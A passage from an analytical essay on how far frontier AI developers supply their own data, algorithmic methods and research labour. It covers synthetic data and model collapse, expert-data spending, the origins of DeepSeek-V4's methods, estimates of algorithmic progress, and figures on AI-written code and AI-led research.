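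Rewriting training text can help a model even when it adds no facts. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, tested this for its Kimi K2 model in 2025. A version trained ten times on the same encyclopaedic text answered 23.8% of a set of factual questions correctly, while one trained once on each of ten rewrites answered 28.9% correctly. *BeyondWeb* (2025), from DatologyAI, uses a similar control, in which the model given only real text trains on it twice, while the others train on it once, along with a rewritten version. Varied wording seems to make a fact easier to learn.

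SYNTH is an extreme case, in which models expanded about 80 million tokens of source material, mainly from Wikipedia, roughly a thousandfold. PleIAs trained three models of the same design, one each on SYNTH, Wikipedia and educational PDFs, and gave the last two extra training in answering questions. The SYNTH model still scored 16 to 17 percentage points higher on multiple-choice tests. But PleIAs' models did substantially worse than some open rivals on tests where broad knowledge of the web helps, because the small set of source articles does not cover that knowledge.

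### Model collapse

If models keep learning from other models' unchecked output, errors and omissions can build up. In the simplest example, a statistician measures 100 people's heights, fits a bell curve to them, draws 100 imaginary people from the curve, fits a new curve to those, and so on. A sample usually misses the very tall and the very short, and with the standard maximum-likelihood fit the expected variance falls by 1% each round. After 100 rounds 37% of it is left, and after 500 rounds less than 1%. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites a proof that the variance converges to zero, so the imaginary people all end up the same height.

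Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed something similar with a language model in *Nature* in 2024. They trained a small model from Meta on Wikipedia text, had it write a new dataset of the same size, trained the next model on that, and repeated the process. Each generation was worse at predicting real text. By the ninth, the model responded to a prompt about medieval architecture with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When they kept 10% of the original data in every round, performance fell only slightly.

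Few developers would throw away all their old data. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) therefore compares replacing the data in each generation with adding new synthetic data to everything collected so far. Replacing it tended to cause collapse, while accumulating it avoided collapse in models of several sizes and types. In a simple statistical model the difference is easy to calculate. If each generation replaces the data, the error after n generations is n times the error after one. If data accumulates, the multiple is

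1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

After ten generations, the error is 10 times the original in the first case and 1.55 times in the second, where it can never exceed 1.65 times.

This result assumes that the training set grows every generation, which makes training more expensive. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* describes a variant that trains on only a sample of the accumulated data, and the error also levels off there. But it also cites work that finds collapse in mixtures of real and synthetic data, and an argument that accumulation only delays the problem. Researchers disagree partly because they define collapse differently. Some mean that models get worse with each generation. Others mean that adding data no longer improves them, which could still happen to a developer who avoids the first problem.

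*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) concludes that collapse is inevitable when models train only on synthetic data, but cites a proof that a high enough proportion of real data keeps training stable. The required proportion depends on the model and the quality of the synthetic text. Yunzhen Feng and colleagues found in *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024) that selecting synthetic examples with even an imperfect verifier could also prevent collapse.

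### What developers pay for expert data

Companies such as Mercor, Surge AI and Scale AI recruit people to write problems, grade answers and build practice environments for AI. According to The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*, Mercor had gross revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in the whole of 2025. About 91% of that revenue came from companies that build foundation models, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are among its top customers.

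Mercor pays roughly two thirds of its revenue to its contractors, according to a Chinese summary of the same documents by 茄子 (2026), *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*. Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI* gives their average pay as $111 an hour, with doctors offered up to $250. These figures imply about 3.7 million hours in six months, or the work of about 3,700 full-time employees. A large developer could hire that many people, but it might not have enough work to keep dermatologists, tax lawyers and number theorists busy all year.

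*Feeding the machine* reports rough estimates that put industry spending on data at more than $10 billion in 2025, nearly all of it by about five companies. That would average around $2 billion each, or about 4% of the $50 billion OpenAI committed to compute for 2026, though the comparison mixes years and companies. A growing part of the spending goes to practice environments, which are simulated workplaces, such as a copy of an online shop, where software can check whether the model completed its task. Anthropic reportedly considered spending over $1 billion on them, according to AllMind's *Silicon Valley bets big on ‘environments’ to train AI agents*.

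Developers can change data suppliers far more easily than chip factories. Many stopped working with Scale AI after Meta bought a large stake in it and hired its chief executive, as *How AI labs use Mercor to get the data companies won’t share* describes. Scale AI's competitors took over the work. Developers depend much more on human experts as a group than on any one supplier.

Models have already replaced some of these workers. In 2023 Fabrizio Gilardi and colleagues found that ChatGPT labelled tweets and news articles about 25 percentage points more accurately than paid crowd workers, at less than $0.003 per label. Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) used a model's judgments instead of human ones to train for harmlessness, although people still rated helpfulness. Some crowd workers now use models to do their work. Veniamin Veselovsky and colleagues estimated in 2023 that 33 to 46% of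 crowd workers on a summarising task had done so, which means that data a developer buys as human-made may be partly synthetic.

Spending on people has kept rising because the work has moved to harder tasks. Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, says demand is three to four times what the company can supply, though he has an interest in saying so. Models may learn to do the harder tasks too. Dagens PS describes Bogdan Grechuk, a mathematician who writes problems for Surge AI that he is sure no model will solve for two years, but ChatGPT then answers them within half an hour. If developers were close to supplying this input themselves, their payments to outside experts should be falling while their models kept improving, but so far they are growing quickly.

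Some of the data AI developers buy may already contain output from their own models. Mercor says it spends three times as much on running AI models as on salaries, according to TrustList's *Mercor raises $750 million at a $20 billion valuation*. If those models come from its customers, a developer that buys Mercor's data is paying partly for its own model's output.

### Whether inherited data counts

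A model that writes training data for its successor learned to write from human text. To write SYNTH's questions, PleIAs adapted the 12-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3, which Google had trained on 12 trillion tokens, 150 times as much text as SYNTH contains. Tracing every token to its origin would mean crediting nearly all of SYNTH to the people who wrote those 12 trillion tokens, and by that rule no developer would ever supply much of its own data.

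This rule seems too strict, because a physicist's discoveries are her own work even though she learned physics from other people's textbooks. But counting every model-written token as the developer's own is too generous, because a paraphrase of an encyclopaedia article gets most of its value from the article.

A fairer method is to measure how much the model's work added. In Moonshot's test, rewriting raised the score from 23.8% to 28.9%, so it accounts for about 18% of the final score even though a model wrote every token in the second version. By the same calculation, practice on checked problems accounts for 78% of R1-Zero's final mathematics score. These percentages are only illustrative, since test scores are a crude measure of progress. They also depend on which input one removes first, because neither model would have scored anything without the human text.

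The inherited text matters less than it first appears for the feedback Grace asks about, because it doesn't improve when the developer's model does. It can still make every generation of models better. In the equation for research input, R = A^s × W^(1−s), the old text is part of W, and s depends on how much the next model gains from better model-made data. That gain could be large in mathematics and programming but is probably small for facts about the world. A developer could therefore be close to supplying its own new data in mathematics and programming while still relying on other people to report recent events.

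## Algorithms: where the methods in a frontier model come from

Only about a quarter to a third of the main methods in DeepSeek-V4, the large language model DeepSeek released in 2026, first appeared in DeepSeek's own publications. Most leading developers disclose too little for such a count, but DeepSeek publishes a detailed technical report with each major model and lets anyone download the model.

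### Fifteen methods in DeepSeek-V4

The larger version of DeepSeek-V4 has 1.6 trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). *DeepSeek-V4* puts the model roughly three to six months behind the best closed models on reasoning tests. The table shows who first published fifteen of the model's methods, but leaves out the earlier work that each method built on.

| Method | What it does | First published by |
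|---|---|---|
| Transformer | lets each token draw on the relevant earlier tokens | Google, 2017 |
| Rotary position embedding | tells the model what order the tokens are in | Zhuiyi Technology, 2021 |
| SwiGLU | controls which signals pass through each layer | Google, 2020 |
| Compressed attention | merges groups of earlier tokens so that long texts need less compute | DeepSeek, 2026 |
| Fine-grained experts | splits each layer into many small networks and uses a few per token | DeepSeek, 2024 |
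| Loss-free load balancing | spreads the work evenly over those small networks | DeepSeek, 2024 |
| Hash routing | assigns tokens to the small networks by a fixed rule | Facebook, 2021 |
| Hyper-connections | gives layers several parallel routes for passing on information | ByteDance, 2024 |
| Multi-token prediction | trains the model to predict more than one token ahead | Microsoft, 2020 |
| Muon | decides how to adjust the parameters at each step of training | independent and university researchers, 2024 |
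| MXFP4 | stores each number in about four bits | Microsoft and five partners, 2023 |
| GRPO | rewards answers that beat the average of several attempts | DeepSeek, 2024 |
| On-policy distillation | has expert models correct a student model's own answers | Tsinghua University and Microsoft, 2023 |
| ZeRO | divides the memory that training needs among many chips | Microsoft, 2019 |
| PyTorch | provides the framework in which researchers write models | Facebook, 2016 |

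DeepSeek was the first to publish four of the fifteen methods, or 27%. Hyper-connections are a borderline case, because ByteDance's version often made training unstable in models with many layers until DeepSeek added a mathematical constraint. Counting them as DeepSeek's raises the share to 33%.

The in-house share also depends on which methods are counted. DeepSeek wrote its own file system, a library for multiplying matrices, a platform for testing AI agents and a technique for preventing sudden failures in training. With those included, 9 of 19 methods are in-house. But DeepSeek-V4 relies on at least five more outside tools, such as Microsoft's Z3 and Amazon's Firecracker, and including them makes it 9 of 24.

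A bigger problem is that a count weights every method equally. The Transformer is the basis of almost every large language model, while SwiGLU is a small improvement to one step inside the Transformer. Some methods also matter only for certain uses. With a million tokens of context, DeepSeek-V4 needs 27% of the arithmetic per token that its predecessor needed, and a tenth of the memory for earlier tokens. Most of this saving comes from compressed attention, which makes much less difference for a short question.

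Even the methods developed in-house build on outside work. GRPO simplifies an algorithm that OpenAI published in 2017, which in turn drew on work by Ronald Williams at Northeastern University in 1992. Developers also acquire methods by hiring. The lead author on the 2023 paper on on-policy distillation is Yuxian Gu, and DeepSeek-V4's author list includes the same name.

Developers copy settings as well as methods. The Korean model A.X K2 has 64 attention heads, the parts of each layer that compare tokens with each other. *A.X K2 Technical Report* attributes this choice partly to results that Moonshot published for its Kimi model. A setting like this may have taken many expensive experiments to find, but anyone who reads the report can use it without repeating them.

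### Free software

DeepSeek pays nothing for PyTorch or most of the other outside software it uses, but such software affects which new methods a developer can use.

Muon, for example, has to process each matrix of parameters as a whole, whereas developers usually split matrices across many chips to save memory. *Dion3* (2026) attributes Moonshot's success in using Muon for very large models partly to luck. Earlier versions of PyTorch and of Nvidia's Megatron-LM happened to store most matrices in one piece, but more recent versions no longer do. Moonshot's model design also helped, because it kept most of the matrices small.

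DeepSeek wrote its own scheme for assigning whole matrices to chips. So a capable developer can replace outside software when it has to, though its engineers then have less time for other work. DeepSeek also gave away the code that overlaps communication and calculation in its expert layers. With this code, the model runs 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast in ordinary use as it does with strong alternatives.

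### Measuring algorithmic progress

Researchers usually express algorithmic progress as a multiple, so a method that reaches the same score with 25 units of compute instead of 100 is a fourfold improvement.

One way to estimate the overall rate is to work out statistically how the performance of many published models depends on compute, data and release date. Anson Ho and colleagues did this in 2024 for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports their finding that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months). This is an improvement of about 2.7 times a year (range 1.8 to 6.3). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a similar range of two to six times a year.

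Other estimates are much higher. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper about government control of AI, gives a range of threefold to sixtyfold improvement a year. At the low end, a developer could repeat a $100 million training run two years later for about $11 million, and at the high end for about $28,000.

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Ho and colleagues' 2024 figure covers only pretraining. For all stages of training together, Cunningham and colleagues list a 2025 estimate of 3.5 times a year by Parker Whitfill and colleagues and a 2026 estimate of ten times a year by Ho. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites a figure of about six for modern models but uses three in its own calculation. Hans Gundlach and colleagues used the falling prices of open models to estimate the cost of running models rather than training them. After they removed the effect of cheaper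 hardware, the price of reaching a fixed score on a science test fell 3.2-fold a year, with a 90% interval of 1.5 to 6.8.

The highest estimate, by Aaron Scher in 2025, concerns how quickly later developers can match a capability a leading model has already reached. These developers know that the goal is achievable, and they can train on text from stronger models. A high rate of catching up therefore partly reflects dependence on others, which makes it a poor guide to r, the returns to research. Using sixty times a year instead of three in Cunningham and colleagues' calculation would raise r from 1 to about 3.7, but most of the increase might come from copying.

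Whitfill has also questioned the lower estimates. More efficient models have tended to be larger too, so it is easy to mistake gains from compute for gains from algorithms when fitting a statistical model. He argues that correcting for this might reduce the estimated total improvement between 2012 and 2023 by about a factor of ten. Recent progress is also harder to estimate because closed developers rarely disclose how much compute they used.

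### Which inventions produced the gains

Experiments can avoid some of these problems by testing one method at a time. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to explain an estimate that language models became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They trained small Transformers, replaced individual components with older versions, and measured how much more compute the models needed. For most components, the older version required less than twice as much compute.

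They also compared a modern Transformer with an LSTM, the type of network it replaced. To reach a modest level of performance, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer, although multiplying the gains from the Transformer's separate components would have predicted 21.7 times. At a higher level of performance, the LSTM needed 29 times as much, and extrapolating to the computing budgets of 2017 gives about 77 times. By contrast, an early Transformer and a modern one improved with scale at almost the same rate.

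Gundlach and colleagues account for a 3,360-fold improvement by 2023. They attribute a factor of 352 to the switch from LSTMs to Transformers and a factor of 3.7 to a better balance between model size and the amount of training text. Together, these two changes make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. Everything else, including all the newer components, contributes a factor of about 2.6.

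Google published the Transformer, and its sister company DeepMind published the better balance between model size and training data in 2022, correcting advice from OpenAI. If this accounting is right, one corporate group was the first to publish the ideas behind most of the measured progress of that decade. That is probably the closest any AI developer has come to outproducing the rest of the world in an input. But publication also made the ideas available to everyone else, and the Transformer built on a translation technique that university researchers had published in 2014.

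The numbers are uncertain. The largest network in these experiments had 29 million parameters, so the results for 2023 depend on a very long extrapolation. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gives a total of 6,930 rather than 3,360 from the same research, though the part that doesn't depend on scale is still about 2.6. Gundlach and colleagues also left out better training data and ways of dividing text into tokens, because existing estimates for these were too unreliable.

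If these results are broadly right, algorithmic progress depends heavily on compute. Cunningham and colleagues summarise them as an improvement of 1.5 times a year at small scale and 2.5 times a year at the frontier. A developer can copy the Transformer for free but gets the full benefit only if it can afford a large model.

### What one developer adds

No one has directly measured how much algorithmic progress a single developer makes without outside help. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) provides the closest evidence. It uses training compute, release date and developer to explain how 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 scored on a test of exam-style questions. Improvements shared by all developers show up in the effect of release date, while the developer effect reflects any lasting advantage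 a particular developer has.

Shared progress made compute 7.5 times as effective between the first and last parts of this period, or roughly 3.5 times a year. Developers also differed widely in how much they got out of their compute. DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much as small developers, and Microsoft got 60.5 times as much. In the full sample, the developer's identity explained about 14% of the variation in scores, shared progress a few per cent and compute 32%. Compute mattered far more among the very best models, accounting for 77% of the top model's performance at the start of the period and 88% at the end.

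These results show little about the importance of methods that everyone already used. All of the leading models were Transformers, so the Transformer can't explain why one scored higher than another. Mertens and colleagues also count good datasets and the use of stronger models as teachers towards a developer's advantage, so that advantage is not purely the developer's own work. Microsoft trained its small Phi models largely on text from OpenAI's models, but the study counts only the compute for training Phi itself, so some of Microsoft's apparent efficiency may be due to OpenAI's work.

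There is also a bias in the other direction, because if a developer discovers a method halfway through the period, most of the gain appears as an effect specific to individual models. These effects are large even within one company, where models at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th.

Counts of published work suggest that no organisation is close to producing most of the field's output. According to Stanford University's AI Index for 2025, companies produced almost 90% of the notable AI models of 2024. OpenAI and Google produced the most, with seven each out of about sixty. Universities, however, contributed more of the hundred most-cited papers than companies did. These counts have the same weakness as the audit, since one paper on the Transformer may be worth more than hundreds of others.

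Governments paid for much of the older research. The US National Science Foundation funded Andrew Barto's work on reinforcement learning, for which he and Richard Sutton later won the Turing Award. Every leading developer now uses reinforcement learning. This example shows that an outside contribution can take so long to matter that a study of recent papers would miss it. *Now More Than Ever, Foundational AI Research and Infrastructure* (Taufer, Mihalcea et al., 2025) uses it to argue for more public funding, but the paper is advocacy, and one success doesn't show how often such grants succeed.

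### Unpublished and rediscovered methods

Closed developers have been publishing less about their main models. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 described the model's size, design and training data. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI withheld all three, along with the training method and the amount of compute, citing competition and safety. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had started to delay strategically important papers on generative AI by six months. Taufer and colleagues quote the Stanford researcher Christopher Manning, who finds it bizarre that papers by Chinese companies are now the best way to learn about language models.

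The public record therefore understates how much closed developers produce themselves. An audit of GPT-4 based on OpenAI's report would credit the company with very little, because the report describes so few methods. A closed developer may also have invented a method and used it for years before someone else published it, in which case the method would look like an outside contribution.

Closed developers also sometimes reveal methods by releasing open-weight models. OpenAI released the gpt-oss models in 2025, and *DeepSeek-V4* cites them for a technique that limits extreme values during training and for a change to how attention works. Without that release, DeepSeek might have had to find both for itself.

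Greater secrecy could also substantially slow progress outside the leading firms. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) points out that improvements may not spread if they depend on private data, secret algorithms or one firm's particular combination of models and hardware.

Independent discovery creates the opposite problem by making a named inventor look more necessary than it was. In June 2023, the Tsinghua and Microsoft team published its paper on on-policy distillation, and Google DeepMind published a closely related method the same month. Without the first team, other developers would have waited only a few more days, but they would still have depended on an outsider. To work out how self-sufficient a developer is, one would need to know whether it would have found the method itself, and how much later.

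### What a developer would lose in isolation

A developer that lost access to new outside ideas would keep everything already published. The methods in DeepSeek-V4 suggest that this would be enough for some time. Six of the fifteen methods in the table are new since DeepSeek-V3, which came out in December 2024. DeepSeek invented one of the six itself, and outsiders had already published the other five.

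Evidence that some of them worked well in practice came later. Moonshot showed in February 2025 that Muon could train large models, using adjustments that DeepSeek then adopted. In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, which stored most of its parameters in MXFP4, and that October the American company Thinking Machines Lab reported good results with on-policy distillation. In the first year or two of isolation, DeepSeek might mainly have lacked the results of other people's experiments. It could have tested the ideas itself, but the tests would have used compute and staff time, and most untested ideas fail.

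Developers have continued to share methods in this way. DeepSeek now applies Muon separately to each attention head, and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* notes that the Chinese models GLM 5 and Kimi K3 also benefited from this change. Each of the three developers has more reason to trust the improvement because the other two have checked it as well.

The losses would grow over time. Suppose that algorithms improve threefold a year and that a developer produces a third of this progress, measured in doublings, as a rough reading of the audit suggests. On its own, its algorithms would improve only 1.44-fold a year. After three years, it would need nine times as much compute to get the same result as a rival that still had access to outside methods.

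This may be too pessimistic, because the developer would rediscover some of what it missed, perhaps with the help of its own AI systems. It may also be too optimistic, because many in-house methods improve on ideas from elsewhere. For example, DeepSeek could fix hyper-connections only because ByteDance had published them.

A large developer could estimate how much it would lose without outside ideas by listing every change to its training methods over the past two years, recording whether each came from inside or outside, and training models without the outside changes. It would have to remove those changes together, because Gundlach and colleagues found that separate gains don't simply multiply. It would also have to test several model sizes, since some methods matter only in large models. If the models without outside changes needed 20% more compute to perform as well, new outside ideas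 would be a minor input. If they needed five times as much, the developer would depend heavily on the rest of the field, even if it had many secrets of its own.

This would still overstate the dependence somewhat, because without the outside ideas the staff would have spent those two years looking for substitutes. A company could estimate how many substitutes its staff would find by having a small team work for a year without access to new papers or outside code. Cunningham and colleagues already ask companies to publish the share of technical advances that AI produces. Recording which advances came from outside the company would take little extra work.

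## Research labour: people trained elsewhere and models that do research

Universities or other companies trained nearly all of the researchers at frontier developers. But the developers' own models now do a growing share of the research, so the developers' supply of research labour is changing faster than their supply of any other input.

### Where the researchers come from

Anthropic had about 940 employees at the end of 2024 and 5,300 on 30 September 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. Its staff grew about 2.7-fold a year. Even if nobody left, 82% of the staff in September had joined in the previous 21 months, and the average employee had been there for about a year. A researcher with a four-year degree and a five-year doctorate arrives with nine years of specialised training, so a year at the company adds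 only about a tenth to that.

No frontier developer employs more than a small fraction of the world's AI researchers. Nobody keeps a census of them, but conference papers allow a rough count. The Canadian company Element AI reported that about 22,400 people published at leading AI conferences in 2018. NeurIPS, one of the largest of these conferences, accepted about 1,000 papers that year and about 5,300 in 2025. If the number of authors grew in proportion, more than 100,000 people now publish at such conferences. Anthropic's entire staff, including non-researchers, would be about 5% of that. Google's 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 lists more than 3,000 authors, or about 3%. Developers probably employ a larger share of the best researchers, since they can outbid universities. But the world total omits many capable engineers who never publish.

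The think tank MacroPolo studied researchers who published at NeurIPS in 2022, whom it treated as roughly the top fifth of the field. It found that 47% had taken their first degree in China and 18% in the United States, while 42% worked in the United States and 28% in China. Among those at American institutions, 38% had first degrees from China and 37% from the United States.

DeepSeek relies much less on other countries for its researchers. In 2025, Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford's Hoover Institution traced the backgrounds of about 200 researchers named on the company's papers. More than half had studied and worked only in China, and about a quarter had spent time at an American institution. China looks self-reliant by this measure, but DeepSeek itself still depends on universities it doesn't run to train its staff.

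DeepSeek may do more than most developers to train its own researchers, because it gives important work to people with little experience. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, described the team in 2024 as mostly recent graduates, doctoral students on internships and people a few years out of university. They learned on the job how to train very large models. Few universities could have taught them this, because few have enough compute.

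### Why developers hire instead of training

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have all run residencies or fellowships in which people from other fields or from universities spend some months doing supervised research. Most participants are already highly educated.

A developer could afford to educate researchers from the start. In 2025 Meta reportedly offered about $250 million over four years to Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old who had left a doctoral programme at the University of Washington. If a doctorate costs $100,000 a year for five years, including a stipend and supervision, the same money would pay for about 500 doctorates.

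Meta had good reasons to prefer Deitke. A company that nearly triples its staff every year can't wait five years for new graduates, and it can't tell in advance which students will become exceptional. The graduates could also leave. The economist Gary Becker pointed out in 1964 that employers have little reason to pay to teach general skills, because workers can take those skills to a firm that pays more. California, where several frontier developers have their headquarters, doesn't enforce clauses that stop employees from joining a competitor.

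Developers therefore spend heavily on keeping their staff. IBTimes UK reports that at the end of June 2026, the shares under Anthropic's outstanding stock options were worth $98.2 billion more than it would cost to exercise the options. About $48 billion of this was in unvested options, which holders generally lose if they resign.

Hired researchers are part of the organisation, but in the feedback Grace asks about, their ability is mostly an outside input. A physicist who joins Anthropic doesn't become a better physicist each time Claude improves. She may get more done with Claude's help, and that extra work is the part Anthropic supplies.

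### What the shares of AI-written code measure

Anthropic publishes the most detailed figures on this help. Its *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The figure covers lines that went into production and that Anthropic could attribute to Claude. Anthropic calls it conservative because the attribution has gaps and some of the remaining lines came from ordinary programs that generate code automatically.

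In an October 2026 prospectus for its public share offering, Anthropic said that Claude made more than 90% of code contributions in September, according to Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026). Anthropic doesn't define a contribution, which could be a line, an edit or a set of edits. Its leaders had already estimated 90% or more for a broader count that included scripts and experimental code, so some of the apparent rise since May may come from a change in what Anthropic counted.

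The volume of code has grown even faster. In the second quarter of 2026 the typical engineer merged 8 times as much code per day as in 2024. For the third quarter, the prospectus puts the figure at more than 45 times. A more than fivefold rise in one quarter would be extraordinary, and the two figures may not be comparable. For example, the first may be a median and the second a mean, and a few engineers who run hundreds of agents could raise the mean without changing the median.

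The 90% and 45 times figures in the prospectus are also hard to reconcile. If each engineer contributes 45 times as much code as in 2024 and Claude writes 90% of it, the other 10% is 4.5 times the engineer's entire 2024 contribution. Engineers are unlikely to be typing that much more code, since Anthropic reports that they increasingly direct and review Claude's work. Automatically generated code may explain some of the difference, or the 90% may be a share of edits while the 45 times is measured in lines.

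Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code and that engineers approved it. The figure had been about 25% in October 2024. Google described a similar measure in 2024 as the number of characters engineers accepted from AI suggestions, divided by the sum of those characters and the ones they typed. An engineer who knew what she wanted to write and let the software finish each line would score highly on such a measure, even if the software saved her only a little typing.

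Even an exact figure for the share of code written by AI would be a poor measure of self-supply. Compilers have written nearly all of the world's machine code for decades by translating what programmers write in more readable languages. This made programmers much more productive, but it doesn't mean that compilers do 99% of the programming. A better measure is how much longer the work would take without the tool.

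### Models that lead research tasks

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index comes closer to measuring research labour because it covers research as well as code. It uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. At AL3, the model does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

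Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* gives the starting point as 1% in March.

Anthropic built the index from internal records such as Slack messages, and used its own models to make the ratings. A person who decides in ten minutes to abandon a bad project may contribute more than an agent that spends a week on it, but the agent leaves many more records.

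OpenAI announced in September 2026 that by its own measurements it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, under human direction. People still choose the company's research priorities, and more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours needed some human intervention. The announcement shows that OpenAI's models can do such tasks, but it does not give the share of the company's total research that they do. OpenAI had said in July that the proportion of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months, a figure that Cunningham and colleagues quote. The starting proportion was undisclosed and probably very low.

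The models do best when someone else sets the goal and a computer can measure success. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code faster without changing the results. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Anthropic warns that these multiples depend on how inefficient the starting code is and don't apply to real training runs.

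In another test, Anthropic asked agents to investigate whether a weak model could supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best possible result. The agents closed 97% in a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of compute. They designed all the experiments, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The method also didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

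Choosing what to do next is harder to test. Anthropic picked 129 moments at which one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, showed models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. In 64% of cases, another model that could see how the session ended preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's. When Anthropic repeated the test at 127 moments where the researcher had chosen well, the models won only about 20% of the time. If the two kinds of moment were equally common, Mythos Preview would win about 42% of the time. Good choices are presumably more common than wrong turns, so its overall win rate is probably lower.

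Outside researchers have found similar weaknesses. In July 2026 Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS. The agents did all of the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. A repeat of one case with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome. Two papers are too few to establish a general success rate, and authors may judge a rival answer to their own question harshly. Still, the agents did nearly everything that a count of code would measure without producing research that experts accepted.

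### More code is not proportionally more progress

Anthropic has found no sustained twofold acceleration in AI progress. This is consistent with its figures on code, because research also needs compute, which Claude can't make. In March 2026, the median respondent in a poll of 130 employees on its research teams estimated that they produced about 4 times as much with Mythos Preview as they would without any AI. If labour has a weight of one third in research, as salaries' share of training costs suggests, quadrupling its productivity multiplies total research input by 4^(1/3), or about 1.6. Labour would have to become 8 times as productive to double the total.

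Even the fourfold estimate is doubtful, because people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In early 2025 METR asked 16 experienced open-source developers to do 246 tasks on software they knew well, and randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. The developers took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards believed it had made them 20% faster. The tools have improved a lot since then, so the slowdown is out of date, but the developers' misjudgement is still a reason to distrust self-reports. Anthropic cites METR's work and expects that the true gain in March was somewhat lower than its staff estimated.

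A later METR experiment probably underestimated how useful AI was to developers. Some no longer wanted to work without AI, so they kept the tasks for which they thought it would help most out of the experiment.

Studies of finished software also find that output grows more slowly than code. The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang reported in 2026 that AI raised developers' coding activity by up to 180% but the number of software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding increase in downloads. If every doubling of code had the same effect, it would bring about 19% more releases, so 8 times as much code would mean 1.7 times as many releases, and 45 times as much would mean 2.6 times as many. Anthropic's engineers may convert code into results at a different rate, and a release is only a rough measure of useful work.

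In mid-2025, when AI was writing more than 30% of Google's new code, Pichai estimated that it had made the company's engineers about 10% faster.

Review accounts for some of the lost progress. Anthropic has found that as Claude writes more code, people can't check it quickly enough. An automatic reviewer now reads every proposed change, and Anthropic estimates that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its website. Employees also have far more ideas and prototypes than the company can pursue.

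AI does some work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. Counting this as four years of research labour would overstate its value. The work was worth what Anthropic would have been willing to pay for it, which was apparently less than four years' salary.

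### AlphaEvolve and the search engine

AlphaEvolve, which also helped design Google's chips, is a rare example of AI speeding up its own development for which there are published figures. Google's Gemini models propose changes to a program, a computer runs and scores each version, and the best versions become the starting point for the next round. In 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve had found a better way to divide up the large matrix multiplications in Gemini's training. This made one important piece of code 23% faster and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. Whitfill and Wu cite this result as an example of AI speeding up AI research.

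In Grace's example, a 10% better search engine let Google make its next improvement 0.05% faster. The 1% cut in training time from AlphaEvolve's code is about 20 times as large. The gap is smaller if the code helps only with final training runs, which used about a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. If the share was the same at Google, the code would save 0.1% of Google's research and development compute, or twice Grace's figure.

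AlphaEvolve's gain has a ceiling, like the gain from faster search. If making the code 23% faster saved 1% of training time, that code must have taken up about 5% of training time. Even making it instantaneous would therefore save Google only about 5% of training time. Cunningham and colleagues likewise note that code already running at half of a chip's maximum speed can at best become twice as fast.

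The strength of the loop depends on how much each saving helps Google find the next one. On Cunningham and colleagues' figures, 1% better efficiency adds about 0.065 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and each point raises engineers' productivity by about 9%. A 1% saving would lead to about 0.6% more research effort, which would eventually produce another 0.6% of efficiency if r, the returns to research, is 1. Over all the rounds, the original 1% would grow to about 2.4%. In Grace's web search example, each round was only a two-hundredth of the one before, so research with AI feeds back far more strongly, although its rounds still get smaller. The 9% is probably too high, so the real total is likely to be below 2.4%.

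AlphaEvolve also improved how Google assigns jobs to computers in its data centres, which recovers on average 0.7% of the company's computing capacity. This probably saves more compute than the faster training, because it applies to search, video and advertising as well as AI.

### How much of its research labour Anthropic supplies

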